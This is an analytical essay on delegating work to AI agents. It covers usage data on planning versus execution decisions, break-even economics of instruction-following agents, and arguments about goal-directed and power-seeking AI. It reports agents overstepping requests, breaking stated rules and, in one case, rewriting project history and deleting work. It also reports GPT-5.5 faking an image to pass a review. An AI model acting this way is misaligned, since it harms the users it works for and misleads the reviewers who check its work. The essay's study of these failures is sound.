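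For example, a sales manager asks Claude for a program that produces the monthly report. The manager says the report should cover the accounting month and subtract returns, and Claude decides to flag any region that has sent no figures. The manager has made two of the three planning decisions, or 67 percent. Claude then picks the programming language, names the files, writes the tests and chooses the commands, while the manager specifies how to query the database. The manager has made one of the five execution decisions, or 20 percent.

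On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions, and Claude made the rest. Users therefore kept more control over what to do than over how to do it. American employees similarly told the Federal Reserve that they choose their methods more often than their tasks. Claude's 30 percent share of the planning decisions is more relevant here because these decisions include what counts as finished, which an agent that only carries out instructions would often have to ask about.

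The two percentages don't give the user's overall share of decisions, because that share depends on how finely the model divides the work. With ten planning and ten execution decisions, the user would have made nine of the twenty, or 45 percent. If the model split the same execution work into ninety decisions, the user's share would fall to 25 percent.

### Can the split be trusted?

Anthropic checked its labels for the type of work against the software's automatic log. The log showed code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. This supports those labels, but a log of changed files can't show whose idea a change was. Anthropic also compared its classifiers with a strong reference model, and they agreed on most sessions. However, two language models can make the same mistake, and Anthropic notes that sessions may be too long and complex to assume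 that human labels are correct.

Some decisions have no obvious owner. If Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks the second, the user made the choice, but Claude decided what the options were. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user has the formal authority and Claude has a good part of the real authority. Other decisions may be missing from the list. If Claude adds up gross sales without mentioning returns, nothing in the conversation looks like a decision, even though that choice could mislead the board.

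A decision labeled as execution can still be important. Anthropic counts the choice of programming language as execution, but a company that has to maintain the program for ten years may care more about the language than about anything in the plan.

The study also excludes non-interactive use, such as an agent that another program starts every night. Anthropic describes this use as a substantial share of activity. Nobody is present to plan during those runs, so including them would probably raise the agent's share of planning decisions. But whoever set up the runs may have made many of those decisions beforehand, in instructions that a count within the session could easily miss.

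Anthropic sells Claude Code, and outsiders can't check the labels against the private sessions. Writing about earlier research, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) noted that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary. It also has an interest in reassuring customers that they remain in charge. A finding that people decide what to build and the agent works out how to build it serves both interests. That makes an independent analysis desirable, but it is only a weak reason to think the result is wrong.

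### Expert users get more work per request

A typical session had about four requests from the user. Claude took about ten actions per request on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The number of actions rose with the user's expertise, which a model rated on a five-point scale. A request led to about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with about twelve actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

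Expertise here means knowledge of the task. An accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce counts as an expert on that task. The obvious explanation for the longer runs is that people who can fill the important gaps in their instructions at the start don't have to come back as often. If so, better instructions would lead to more delegation.

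The evidence for this is suggestive, but the raw numbers overstate it. When Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9 percent more actions. The four steps from novice to expert would add about 41 percent, whereas the raw difference is 140 percent. Much of that gap therefore seems to come from what experts work on. The expertise rating also depends partly on how precisely users phrase their directions, so precision and expertise aren't separate findings.

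An agent can do a lot of work while following close instructions, so the number of actions it takes is a poor measure of how many choices it makes. Claude still took about eight actions per request when users made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, compared with about sixteen when Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions.

Users who knew more about the subject also got better results. Novice sessions reached "verified success" 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for sessions rated intermediate or higher. To count as a verified success, a session must be judged successful by a model that also finds hard evidence, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent of everyone else. Most of the benefit came from reaching the intermediate level, so a delegator apparently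 needs a working grasp of the subject more than mastery of it. Some of this may be circular, since a user whom Claude keeps correcting gets a lower expertise rating, and those sessions may be going badly anyway.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how closely people supervise the agent. The median turn, measured from when Claude started work to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026, then got somewhat shorter as many new users arrived.

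Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, and concludes that users were giving the agent more freedom and that the models could have handled even more. But how long an agent runs is only a rough measure of its freedom. A test suite can run for forty minutes without requiring any decisions, and a faster model can make the same decisions in less time.

Experienced users let Claude act without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. New users interrupted 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for experienced users. People seem to stop approving each step and start watching for trouble instead. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the drop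 in approvals may come from users finding the setting that turns those requests off.

On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. It also stopped to ask on these complex tasks more often than users interrupted it. Claude itself sorted a sample of its stops by reason.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
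| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third reason is explicitly about what the request left out, but the user also hadn't settled the choice between approaches. Together these two reasons account for just under half of the stops. A missing password is more like the nurses' missing linen, because judgment can't remove either obstacle.

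Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or correct something, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Only 5 percent were to change the requirements. Claude probably should have asked first in at least some of the 32 percent. Asking more often on difficult tasks is a good sign, but Anthropic concedes that Claude may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions.

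Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude may have become better at filling gaps in requests, which would mean it was exercising more judgment, or the staff may have become better at writing requests, which would mean it was exercising less. The records don't show which explanation is correct.

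Some of the judgment people contribute doesn't come as an answer to an agent's question. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) is a case study in which a person and a coding agent worked to speed up a kernel, a small low-level program. The agent asked 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current result or stop. The person sent 162 messages. The large improvements came after the person asked a question that sent the agent to a different part of the system, or refused to accept that the agent had reached a limit. None followed a message that gave the agent information it lacked. The agent already had the tools to make the measurements that led to each improvement, but hadn't used them on its own. This is only one project, but it suggests that deciding when a result is good enough can demand more judgment than filling in a missing detail.

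### Handing over whole tasks

The latest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, from June 2026, also measures delegation outside coding. Anthropic (2026) scored how much freedom Claude had to make decisions in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Apps, games and presentations scored high, while translations and calculations scored low because the request largely determines the answer.

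For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more freedom in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat product or Cowork, its agent for office work. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it arose because people delegated more of the same tasks in Claude Code, and the rest because they asked for different things there. The clearest case is blog posts, for which the requests were similar in both places, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single user request. Part of the overall difference comes from the models, but it was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet models.

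Writing a blog post presumably involves about as many choices in either product, but how many of them the user makes depends a great deal on the software.

The index also classes conversations as "automated" if users ask Claude to complete a task with little or no input from them. PPC Land reports that, in the March edition, 53 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026 were collaborative, up one point since November, so at most 47 percent were automated. But the automated group includes both requests that leave little to decide, such as "translate this document", and conversations in which the user keeps correcting the result, such as asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual. The automated share therefore measures how people talk to Claude more than how much they leave it to decide.

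OpenAI's records show people giving larger tasks to Codex, its coding and work agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a sample. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take such a person more than eight hours rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent by May 2026.

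This measure counts users, so a person with one large request among hundreds counts the same as someone who sends only large requests. A large request also doesn't have to be open-ended. Converting a thousand files to a new format might take a person all day but involve three decisions. The first message in a conversation was over twice as likely as the fourth to ask for more than an hour's work. People seem to start with a large request and then narrow it once they see the result.

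More than a quarter of Codex users (26.6 percent) also used "skills", which are reusable instructions for complex workflows. A skill is like the standing rule on returns, which the manager writes once and the agent applies every month. If skills become common, the agent could take on larger assignments without having to fill any more gaps with its own judgment. All these figures come from OpenAI, which has a financial incentive to promote Codex, as The Next Web points out.

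Anthropic's staff have taken delegation further than most. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent 80 percent of elapsed session time waiting for a person.

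An agent can wait 80 percent of the time without needing much human judgment. It might work for two minutes and then wait eight while its user is in a meeting, and it may be waiting for an answer, an approval or just the next assignment. A better sign of strain on users is that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Most of them presumably don't read it all, so some of the agents' decisions stand because nobody checks them.

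### Choices that agents got wrong

None of these company studies counts the decisions an agent made but should have left to the user. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which uses 20,574 sessions that developers had made public, about a quarter of them from SWE-chat. They looked for breakdowns, defined as problems revealed by a developer's objection or correction. GPT-5.4 extracted the candidates, and a second pass discarded almost half for lack of evidence in the conversation, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

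In 27 percent of the breakdowns, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44 percent of those the request had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination and got one continuously scrolling page instead of separate pages. In 10 percent of the breakdowns, the agent went beyond the request, for example by changing the code when the developer had only asked a question about it.

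The most common problem, at 38 percent, was that the agent broke a rule the developer had stated. Better judgment about gaps in instructions would do little to prevent these failures. In AM-Bench, however, agents with complete instructions hardly ever broke a constraint. The two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues counted only failures. Real sessions also contain many rules about how to work, such as not asking for confirmation, that AM-Bench doesn't test.

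Tang and colleagues traced 15 percent of breakdowns of every type to an underspecified instruction, which is about 2,500 cases, or one for every eight sessions. That rate may be the most useful number in these records for estimating how often agents fill gaps badly, though the model's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72 percent of the time. It is probably an underestimate, because the conversations don't record problems that developers quietly fixed or never noticed. Like the surveys of software requirements, it also excludes gaps that someone filled well.

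Most breakdowns only wasted the developer's time and effort and reduced their trust. Eleven did damage that was hard to undo, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Where the conversation showed a fix, 91 percent of fixes came after the developer objected, and only 3 percent came from the agent correcting itself without prompting. An agent working overnight would not have a developer watching who could object, as these agents did.

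Counting interruptions misses most of the corrections users make to an agent's work. Tang and colleagues report that users in SWE-chat interrupted the agent in 5 percent of interactions but pushed back against its output in 41 percent of turns.

### Why use is a poor guide to demand

All these records measure how much discretion agents used. Four things that could happen to the sales report show how much this can differ from the discretion the work demands.

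| What happens | What a count of decisions records | Did the work demand judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the order of the regions | A decision by the agent | No, any order would do |
| The agent drops the missing region without asking | A decision by the agent | Yes, and the agent got it wrong |
| The manager dictates a layout that the agent would have copied from last month anyway | A decision by the user | No |
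| The manager writes the report personally because a major customer is about to leave | Nothing | Yes |

The last row may matter most, because people choose which work to give an agent. Suppose 40 of an analyst's 100 assignments call for judgment, and the analyst gives an agent 10 of those and 50 of the 60 routine ones. One in six assignments in the agent's records would then call for judgment, compared with two in five of all the analyst's assignments.

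People do seem to choose this way. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer, which gives users a reason to do the longest ones themselves or break them up. In the June index, Anthropic linked survey answers to the usage of about 9,700 people. Managers made up 23 percent of the respondents, but management tasks were only 4 percent of sessions, so managers are apparently bringing Claude their other work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often said that their work needed judgment, awareness of context and reasoning about the situation, and they presumably don't hand over much of that work.

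Selection can also have the opposite effect. People may give an agent a vague, exploratory job because they don't know what they want and they lose little if the attempt fails. Selection by expected success probably has the stronger effect in paid work, but these studies measure neither effect.

The balance will also shift as agents improve. If users give a better agent harder assignments, the share of decisions it makes could stay the same while the work demands much more of it. Based on what freelancers would charge, Anthropic estimated that the average Claude Code session became 27 percent more valuable over the seven months of its study, so the work users brought had evidently changed.

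In its February study, Anthropic described the autonomy that agents exercise as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The 70 and 20 percent figures also depend on all three. A different default setting or more cautious users could change both figures even if the assignments stayed the same.

Better records could come closer to measuring how much judgment the work demands. A developer could draw a random sample of the decisions its agent made, show each one to the user afterwards, and ask whether a different choice would have mattered and whether the user would rather have been asked. That would separate trivial choices, such as the order in which a report lists regions, from important ones, such as leaving a region out. To learn about the assignments that never reach an agent, researchers would have to start with everything a person had to do in a given month and record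 which parts the person didn't delegate.

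## Can an agent that only follows instructions pay its way?

An instruction-following agent is worth using if it saves more time than people spend briefing it, answering its questions, checking its work and redoing what it got wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues published figures for most of these when they tested models on GDPval. The GDPval tasks were unusually well specified, which suits such an agent.

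### A break-even formula

Suppose an expert gives a task to an agent, reviews the result and does the whole task alone if the result isn't good enough. Let $H$ be the time the expert needs to do the task, $M$ the agent's time, $R$ the review time and $w$ the agent's success rate. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H.$$

In their 2025 data, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ averaged 109. GPT-5 succeeded 39 percent of the time and worked about 90 times as fast as a person, so $M$ was about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is $4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404$, or about 360 minutes, which saves the expert 44 minutes.

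The formula leaves out the time it takes to explain the task. If the agent needs $S$ minutes more explanation than a human colleague would, delegating to it saves time only when

$$S < wH - R - M.$$

On the 2025 figures, the right-hand side is 44 minutes, so a sales manager who spent an hour writing down what an experienced analyst already knows would lose 16 minutes by using the agent.

Success rates have since risen a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that the model matched or beat the human expert on 84.9 percent of GDPval comparisons. This is the newest figure the formula can use, because OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives only a rating relative to other models. If the other times haven't changed, the expected total falls to about 175 minutes, and the manager can spend 230 minutes on extra explanation before the saving disappears.

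The table gives this break-even point under different conditions. A question costs the manager ten minutes in these examples.

| Conditions | Break-even at 39% success | Break-even at 84.9% success |
|---|---|---|
| Review takes 109 minutes | 44 minutes | 230 minutes |
| Review takes half as long | 99 minutes | 284 minutes |
| Agent asks six questions | No saving | 170 minutes |
| Half the review time and six questions | 39 minutes | 224 minutes |

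The table holds the success rate fixed, but questions are meant to raise it. On a 404-minute task, a ten-minute question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least 2.5 percentage points. On a half-hour task, it would have to raise it by 33 points. Agents that ask many questions therefore suit long assignments much better than short ones.

4o4 AI's *Management as AI superpower* describes a rule from the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who adds up the time spent writing the prompt, waiting and evaluating the output. If the total is half an hour, an agent must succeed more than 50 percent of the time to be worth using on a one-hour task, but only more than 5 percent of the time on a ten-hour task.

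### How much the answer depends on the figures

Review takes up more than 60 percent of the expected time at the newer success rate, so the 109-minute estimate matters. It comes from experts grading a task for the first time, and a manager who ordered the report and knows what it is for may be quicker. The formula also leaves out the time people spend reviewing one another's work. If a colleague's report would take an hour to review, the 2025 break-even rises from 44 to about 67 minutes.

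The standard for success matters even more. When other experts reassessed GPT-5's losing entries, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. Only about 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A delegator who accepts anything usable would have to redo about 18 percent of tasks instead of 61 percent, and the break-even would be close to 220 minutes. Lowering the standard this way has nearly the same effect as replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5.

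Serious mistakes could erase most or all of the savings from using GPT-5. About 3 percent of its failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, which comes to roughly 1.8 percent of all tasks. If each uncaught mistake of this kind cost 50,000 dollars, skipping review would add an expected loss of 915 dollars per task, more than the 361 dollars it costs to have the expert do the task. If a reviewer caught 95 percent of these mistakes, the expected loss would still be 46 dollars per task, compared with a saving of about 54 dollars from using GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such losses.

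They also consider an expert who keeps asking for new attempts. If attempts are independent, the expected time approaches $(M+R)/w$, or 291 minutes at the 2025 success rate. But an agent that doesn't know the company's rule on returns will probably get it wrong again, so another attempt helps less with a gap in the brief than with a careless slip. (An expert who corrects the prompt between attempts can do better than the formula suggests.)

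The biggest problem here is that these success rates come from models that fill gaps in their instructions. Even a request that experts rate as well specified leaves choices open, and GPT-5.5 made those choices without further instruction. An agent that strictly followed instructions would have stopped. If it had to ask about ten choices, and each question took five minutes, the questions alone would use up the 2025 saving, but less than a quarter of the newer one.

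Stopping also makes it harder to hand over several steps at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that can either check each step of the AI's work or let the AI complete several steps and check only the last output. If checking one output takes $t$ minutes and the AI succeeds at each of $n$ steps with probability $q$, checking every step takes $nt/q$ minutes on average, and checking only the last output takes $t/q^n$.

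If a task has five steps, each check takes a person ten minutes, and failed work is redone until it passes, an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of steps needs about 56 minutes of human time when every step is checked and 17 minutes when only the last is. At a success rate of 60 percent, checking every step is faster, at 83 minutes against 129. The two methods take the same time when the success rate per step is about 67 percent. An agent that stops at a gap in its instructions in the second step can't save time by running unchecked to the end, however good it is at the other four steps.

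These calculations are still about test tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that models overtook the human baseline on GDPval within months, while AI's economic effects remained muted. The time firms spend finding tasks, explaining them and fitting them together could explain part of this gap, and the prices and failures of products already on the market give some idea of its size.

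### Bots that repeat recorded steps

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats recorded steps on a computer, such as copying an order from an email into a billing system. Its bots use no judgment, and firms have bought them for well over a decade.

Agents that only follow instructions have paid best in very high-volume work. Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015) studied the British mobile operator Telefónica O2, which had more than 160 bots doing jobs such as moving a customer's number to a new SIM card. The bots handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, and the researchers estimated a three-year return on investment of 650 to 800 percent. O2's success may not be typical, because companies whose bots fail are less likely to invite researchers in. Drawing on projects in 20 countries, EY reports in *Get ready for robotic process automation* that 30 to 50 percent of initial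 projects fail, although many deployments succeed. EY is often called in after a first attempt has failed, so its estimate may be too high.

Maintaining a bot often costs more than recording the steps it follows. McKinsey's *Burned by the bots* warns that a new regulation requiring minor changes to an application form can disrupt months of work on a bot. Eduardo Diquez, whose company sells support for robotic process automation, cites a finding by the research firm Forrester that bots break at least weekly at 45 percent of companies. Once a firm has hundreds of bots, according to McKinsey's *To succeed with bots, humans need to play a bigger role*, change requests and technical exceptions can halt all of them unless it is clear who maintains them.

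A bot's instructions cost the same to write and maintain however many cases it handles, so whether it pays for itself depends on the number of cases. Suppose a bot saves five minutes per case and needs ten hours of upkeep a month. At 10,000 cases a month it saves 833 hours, far more than the upkeep takes. At 100 cases it saves a little over eight hours, less than the upkeep takes, so it would never recover the cost of building it.

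Exceptions reduce the saving further. If one case in ten falls outside the recorded steps, and a person needs 15 minutes to work out what happened and finish it, the average saving drops from 5 minutes to 3.5. If one case in three does, there is no saving. This may be one reason why, as McKinsey observes, automating 30 percent of tasks doesn't necessarily cut costs by 30 percent.

Vendors have responded by adding the abilities the bots lacked. UiPath, one of the largest, launched a platform in 2025 that combines bots with AI agents and passes some decisions to people. *RPA's Dirty Secret*, a sales pitch from the rival vendor Kognitos, claims that building an automation is only about 20 percent of the work and that the rest is dealing with exceptions and constant change. Kognitos therefore sells automation that can "ask, learn, and continue". Asking and remembering the answer would make a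 bot much more useful without giving it much freedom to decide for itself.

General-purpose agents aren't yet an obvious replacement for a working bot. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 51.4 percent for that model and 41.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 69 percent for GPT-6 Astra on its own version of the test. None of these scores would justify letting an agent handle half a million transactions a month unsupervised, although moving a number to a new SIM card is probably much simpler than the workflows in the test. It may make more sense to have an agent write and repair the bots, which would reduce upkeep and keep the daily work predictable.

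### Customer service from a script

Call centres have long given human staff a script, and a supervisor to handle anything the script doesn't cover. Firms have clearly found this arrangement worth paying for, and an instruction-following agent works in roughly the same way.

Current models follow a company's written policies very well in tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.0 percent on Tau2-bench Telecom, where the agent handles customer service for a phone company. Another language model plays the customer, and real callers may be angrier, vaguer or more inventive.

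An agent can also save staff time even if it fails in most conversations. Suppose a staff member needs ten minutes per conversation, and a failed attempt by the agent adds three minutes because the customer has to explain everything again. The agent then saves staff time as long as it resolves more than about 23 percent of conversations. This counts only the company's time, though, and a customer who gives up in frustration is hard to tell from one whose problem is solved.

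The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. In 2025 its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The assistant continued to handle a large share of the work.

Sometimes the buyer wants a strict agent. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. A bot that could only repeat the policy or pass him to a person would have been less fluent, but it would have cost the airline less.

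### Freelance projects with complete briefs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers much less repetitive work. It includes 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis, most of which freelancers had already sold. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. Reviewers compare the agent's version with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

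In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 that November. Better models explain only part of the rise. The first agents that worked through a computer desktop had an hour per attempt by default, and each attempt cost $2.34 on average. By the time of Fable 5, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

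The briefs were complete enough for a professional to work from. The freelancer who had done each job supplied the brief and input files, and the researchers went back with questions if something was missing. They excluded jobs that required contact with the client or membership of a team, and they told the agents not to ask questions. The 41.3 percent is therefore the success rate on work that someone else had already specified.

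Even complete briefs didn't specify everything, however. One project asks for a 60-second animated advertisement that builds trust in a tree-care company's brand. The only input file is a voiceover, so the agent has to decide nearly everything that appears on screen. Another project asks the agent to redesign an engagement ring around a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts but still looked unprofessional, partly because the prongs holding the stone were crude. A jeweller wouldn't need to be told to avoid that.

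Mazeika and colleagues first tried to score the projects with detailed checklists and found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Even with the brief and the finished product in front of them, they couldn't write down everything that made it acceptable. A client writing instructions before the work is done would presumably do worse.

Most of the early failures had little to do with judgment. In 2025, 36 percent of the agents' results were incomplete and 18 percent included corrupted files. Some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The rise in the score since then is good evidence that agents have become more skilled, but weaker evidence that they have become better at working out what clients leave unsaid.

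Reviews in the index took only 11.4 minutes on average, so for a median project and a 41.3 percent success rate, the formula allows about four and a half hours of extra explanation. But Mazeika and colleagues say these reviews were quick because the errors were often glaring, and they expect reviews to take longer as the work improves. If a review takes 109 minutes, as in GDPval, the allowance falls to about three hours.

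AI can't yet take over this checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.3 percent. So at most about one in three of the projects the judge accepted met the human reviewers' standard. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a reviewer had to open the 3D file to discover that the actual bathroom model was malformed.

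The cost of running the agent can matter too. At a 41.3 percent success rate, an attempt at a 200-dollar project is worth at most 83 dollars on average, before subtracting the time people spend on the brief and the review. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to 150 dollars per project. It set that limit high enough that most attempts wouldn't reach it, but an attempt that did would lose money on a typical project.

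### Spreading the cost of instructions

People who expect instruction-following agents to remain viable can point out that firms can change the work to suit them. O2 and the call centres made their work uniform enough for workers with very little discretion. Firms can also write down what they know. Suppose a manager spends eight hours writing a handbook for the monthly sales report. The handbook makes up for that time after 11 reports at GPT-5's success rate, and after three at GPT-5.5's. The agent can ask about anything the handbook missed, and the manager can add the answer.

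Questions are also becoming less disruptive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a question in Codex and keep working on the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. The agent spends less time waiting, but the manager still takes just as long to answer.

The opposing view is that all of this works only when the next assignment resembles the last one. Suppose the manager wants to know why a large customer left. The second day's work depends on what the agent finds on the first, so writing a complete brief would mean doing most of the investigation. The agent could ask what to do at each step, but the manager would have to follow the work closely enough to answer, and after enough questions might as well have done it. Stored instructions also go out of date. If the sales handbook needed two hours of changes every month, that alone would take nearly three times the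 44 minutes available at the 2025 success rate. Some standards, as in the ring example, are also easier to recognise than to write down.

The newer success rate weakens this second argument but doesn't refute it. If review time grows in proportion to the task, delegating can be worthwhile even when the extra explanation takes up to 57 percent of the time a person would need to do the task, compared with 11 percent in 2025. Most one-off jobs that someone can describe in advance would fit within that limit. The investigation still wouldn't, because the success rate comes from tasks with all their context supplied, and nobody could write down the investigation's context on the first day.

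| Kind of work | Does an instruction-following agent pay? |
|---|---|
| Identical transactions in large numbers | Yes, if exceptions are rare and the software seldom changes |
| Customer questions that a written policy covers | Yes, if customers can easily reach a person |
| A recurring report with stable rules | Yes, after a few uses of the same instructions |
| A long one-off project that a client can describe in advance | Often, if the agent is skilled and someone can check the result |
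| A quick favour for a colleague | Seldom, because one question can use up the saving |
| An investigation whose next step depends on the last | Rarely, because the delegator has to keep deciding |
| Design work with standards that are hard to put into words | Only if bad work is quick to spot and attempts are cheap |

Some work is hard to delegate to any agent because nobody can tell in time whether it went well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that slow feedback and scarce experts make such work so expensive to check that firms have an incentive to use agents even when they can't afford human oversight. More detailed instructions wouldn't solve that problem. Neither would an agent with better judgment, because the delegator would have no affordable way to tell that its judgment was better.

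An agent that is worth what it costs can still lose customers to one that needs less explanation. The experts' time in GDPval is worth about 54 dollars an hour. If a rival agent needs an hour less explanation per task and is otherwise the same, a customer should be willing to pay up to 54 dollars more per task, which is far more than the 76 cents or so that GPT-5 cost per task. Developers evidently see the demand. Anthropic advertises Claude Fable 5.2 for "large, loosely defined problems", and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks only when the answer could change the outcome.

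## Does the demand for judgment push AI toward pursuing goals?

Customers have good reason to pay more for an agent that needs less explanation. Some writers on AI risk expect this demand to produce AI systems that pursue aims of their own. The argument has five steps:

1. Real assignments have gaps that matter.
2. Filling those gaps well requires a model of what the delegator wants.
3. Acting on that model is goal-directed, which means choosing actions because they bring about an outcome, and changing them when circumstances change so that the outcome is still reached.
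4. Buyers reward agents that do this.
5. Developers therefore build AI systems whose goals reach beyond the assignment.

The first four steps are fairly sound, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. An analyst can work out what the board needs from the March report, and act on it, without any plans for April. The fifth step requires a further premise, either about how training shapes AI systems or about what people will ask them to do, and that premise is much less certain than the rest of the argument.

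### Predicting what someone wants

Filling a gap doesn't always require a model of the delegator. The analyst could settle nine of the twelve open choices in the sales report without one. A firm could even handle the missing region with a rule that staff must label every estimate.

Rules work less well when the right answer depends on several facts at once. In *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* ("OpenAI wants ChatGPT to understand your intentions"), Loupia (2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The user has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation, and the message must not reveal it. A rule against using anything from other conversations would keep the pregnancy private, but the model might then propose a restaurant with little that the user can safely eat. To do well, the model has to use the fact without mentioning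 it, so it needs some idea of what the user would want colleagues to know.

But predicting what people want doesn't require wanting the same thing. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system can model agents, including people, without being an agent itself. A program could estimate a 97 percent chance that the manager would object to someone opening the personnel files, print the number and stop. The forecast becomes unprompted judgment only when someone or something acts on it.

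### How much goal-directedness the work needs

If nobody in the missing region answers the phone, an agent that follows a script will stop. A more useful agent emails the regional manager, then looks for the figure in the accounts, and if that fails, prints a labelled estimate. It keeps changing its method so that the board still gets a report it can rely on. This behavior is goal-directed in the sense defined above, so the third step of the argument is nearly true by definition.

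The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relies on a similar concept, agentic planning, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Many tasks people would like to automate seem to need it. Carlsmith adds that developers may find it easier to train systems that plan this way than systems that don't, and that such planning could also emerge as a byproduct of training for something else.

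Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), objects that "goal-directed" covers very different things. An ideal maximiser, at one extreme, ranks every possible state of the world consistently and always acts to reach the best one it can. Most people are much closer to the other extreme, pursuing various things in familiar settings without any such ranking. Grace argues that the economic case for goal-directed AI may favour the weaker sort, while arguments for catastrophe tend to need something near the stronger. For example, the sales manager would pay for an agent that finds another way to reach the region, but would pay nothing extra for one that weighs the report against every other use of the world's resources.

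An agent can fill gaps well without choosing its actions by their outcomes. In *Approval-directed agents*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and then takes the action with the highest rating. Such an agent would also phone the region whose figure is missing, because the manager would approve. But if the figure is probably in a regional employee's private email, and the agent finds that it can read that email, an agent that aims only at a complete report has a reason to do so. The approval-directed agent doesn't, provided it correctly predicts that the manager would be appalled.

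The distinction is less clear in practice, because managers approve of actions largely for the results they expect. An approval-directed agent would therefore still pursue results indirectly, relying on the manager's foresight instead of its own. It would undervalue a clever step whose benefits the manager can't see, and if it predicts approval poorly, it might favour steps that merely look good. Christiano addresses the first problem by letting the manager use AI help when rating actions. Still, the proposal shows that, at least in theory, an agent can exercise unprompted judgment without having a goal of its own.

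### Tools that advise and agents that act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a simpler separation, between calculating the best action and carrying it out. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) quotes the proposal at length before arguing against it. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to accept it or change the settings. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate these two steps, and that tools ought to be the default picture of how advanced AI will work. Such a tool has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

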